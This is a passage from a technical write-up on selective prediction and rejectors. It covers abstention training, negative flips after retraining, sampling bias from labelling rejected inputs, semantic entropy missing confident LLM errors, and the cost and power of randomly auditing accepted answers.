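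Training the model itself to abstain produced 87.5% correct abstention on the main test set and corrected 33 old mistakes, but it lost 140 correct answers. The trained model kept only 23 of the 57 answers that the earlier fine-tuning had corrected, while ReFrain kept 55 at the 0.5% budget. On the science diagrams, the trained model abstained correctly 71.0% of the time, corrected five mistakes and lost just four correct answers. ReFrain can't correct a mistake on an answerable question, because it can only replace an answer with "none of the above".

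Like other rejectors, ReFrain needs retesting whenever the predictor is retrained. With a zero budget, its correct abstention fell from 67.9% before fine-tuning to 61.9% afterwards, even though Zhang trained a new probe and chose a new threshold for each model.

### Training on the rejected inputs

People who handle the rejected inputs also produce labels, which the team can use in the next round of training. In the running example, 10,000 inputs yield 1,000 such labels, and 300 of them correct a mistake. The labels take little extra work, since someone had to answer those inputs anyway.

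But all the new labels come from the tenth of the inputs that the rejector rejected, so they have the same sampling bias as labels from uncertainty sampling. The other 9,000 inputs get no labels, though they contain 500 errors, including 150 negative flips. If the team retrains the predictor on the rejected inputs, those inputs make up more of the training data, and the next version may get worse on inputs that the rejector would have accepted.

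Ambiguous inputs make this worse. Träuble and colleagues mention a photograph that could show either a zucchini or a cucumber. Its entropy stays high, so their method may select it for re-evaluation at every update. A rejector would keep sending similar photographs to people, and the training set would fill with labels that are close to guesses. They also found that re-evaluating random photographs instead of uncertain ones improved accuracy less but caused fewer negative flips. They did no retraining, so this is only a hint about what happens when a team trains on such inputs.

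Confident mistakes are a particular problem with language models. Semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is based on how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers to the same question. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen3 model often gave the same wrong answer every time. These wrong answers had zero semantic entropy, as did many correct ones, so no entropy threshold could separate them. With a small Mistral model on biomedical questions, thresholds set to meet a strict error target let through errors at well above the target rate.

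Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a probe that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The combination generally worked better than entropy alone on three sets of questions, though one entropy method didn't reliably benefit on the hardest set. The probe has to learn from labelled answers, and if the labels come only from rejected inputs, its training data will be missing the confident mistakes.

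The team can also audit accepted answers by having people check a random sample of them. In the running example, an audit of 200 of the 9,000 accepted answers would find about 11 errors, about three of them negative flips. At $5 per check, the audit would cost $1,000, a fifth of what the team already spends on rejected inputs.

Audits add three things that the rejected inputs can't:

- An estimate of the error rate that users actually experience. With 200 checks it is accurate to about three percentage points either way, and with 1,000 to about 1.4.
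- A warning when that rate changes. If the team investigates whenever it finds 17 or more errors in 200, it will do so without cause about 6% of the time. If the true rate has risen from 5.6% to 10%, it will notice about 79% of the time.
- Training labels from the missing nine tenths of the inputs. Each audited answer stands for 45 accepted ones, so a weight of 45 restores the original mix. Such large weights make training less stable, and a team may prefer smaller ones or more audits.

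As with other random labels, the team should keep some of these out of training and use them to set the next threshold. The checks can still miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the accepted inputs, there is a 13% chance that 200 random checks will include none of it.

Random audits also find negative flips slowly, because only 150 of the 9,000 accepted answers are negative flips. Checking 200 answers at random would find about three. A team that still has the old version can instead check only answers on which the two versions disagree, as DISCERN does. With two classes, the versions disagree on 550 of the accepted answers, so 200 checks would find about 55 negative flips. These checks would find none of the 350 errors that both versions make.
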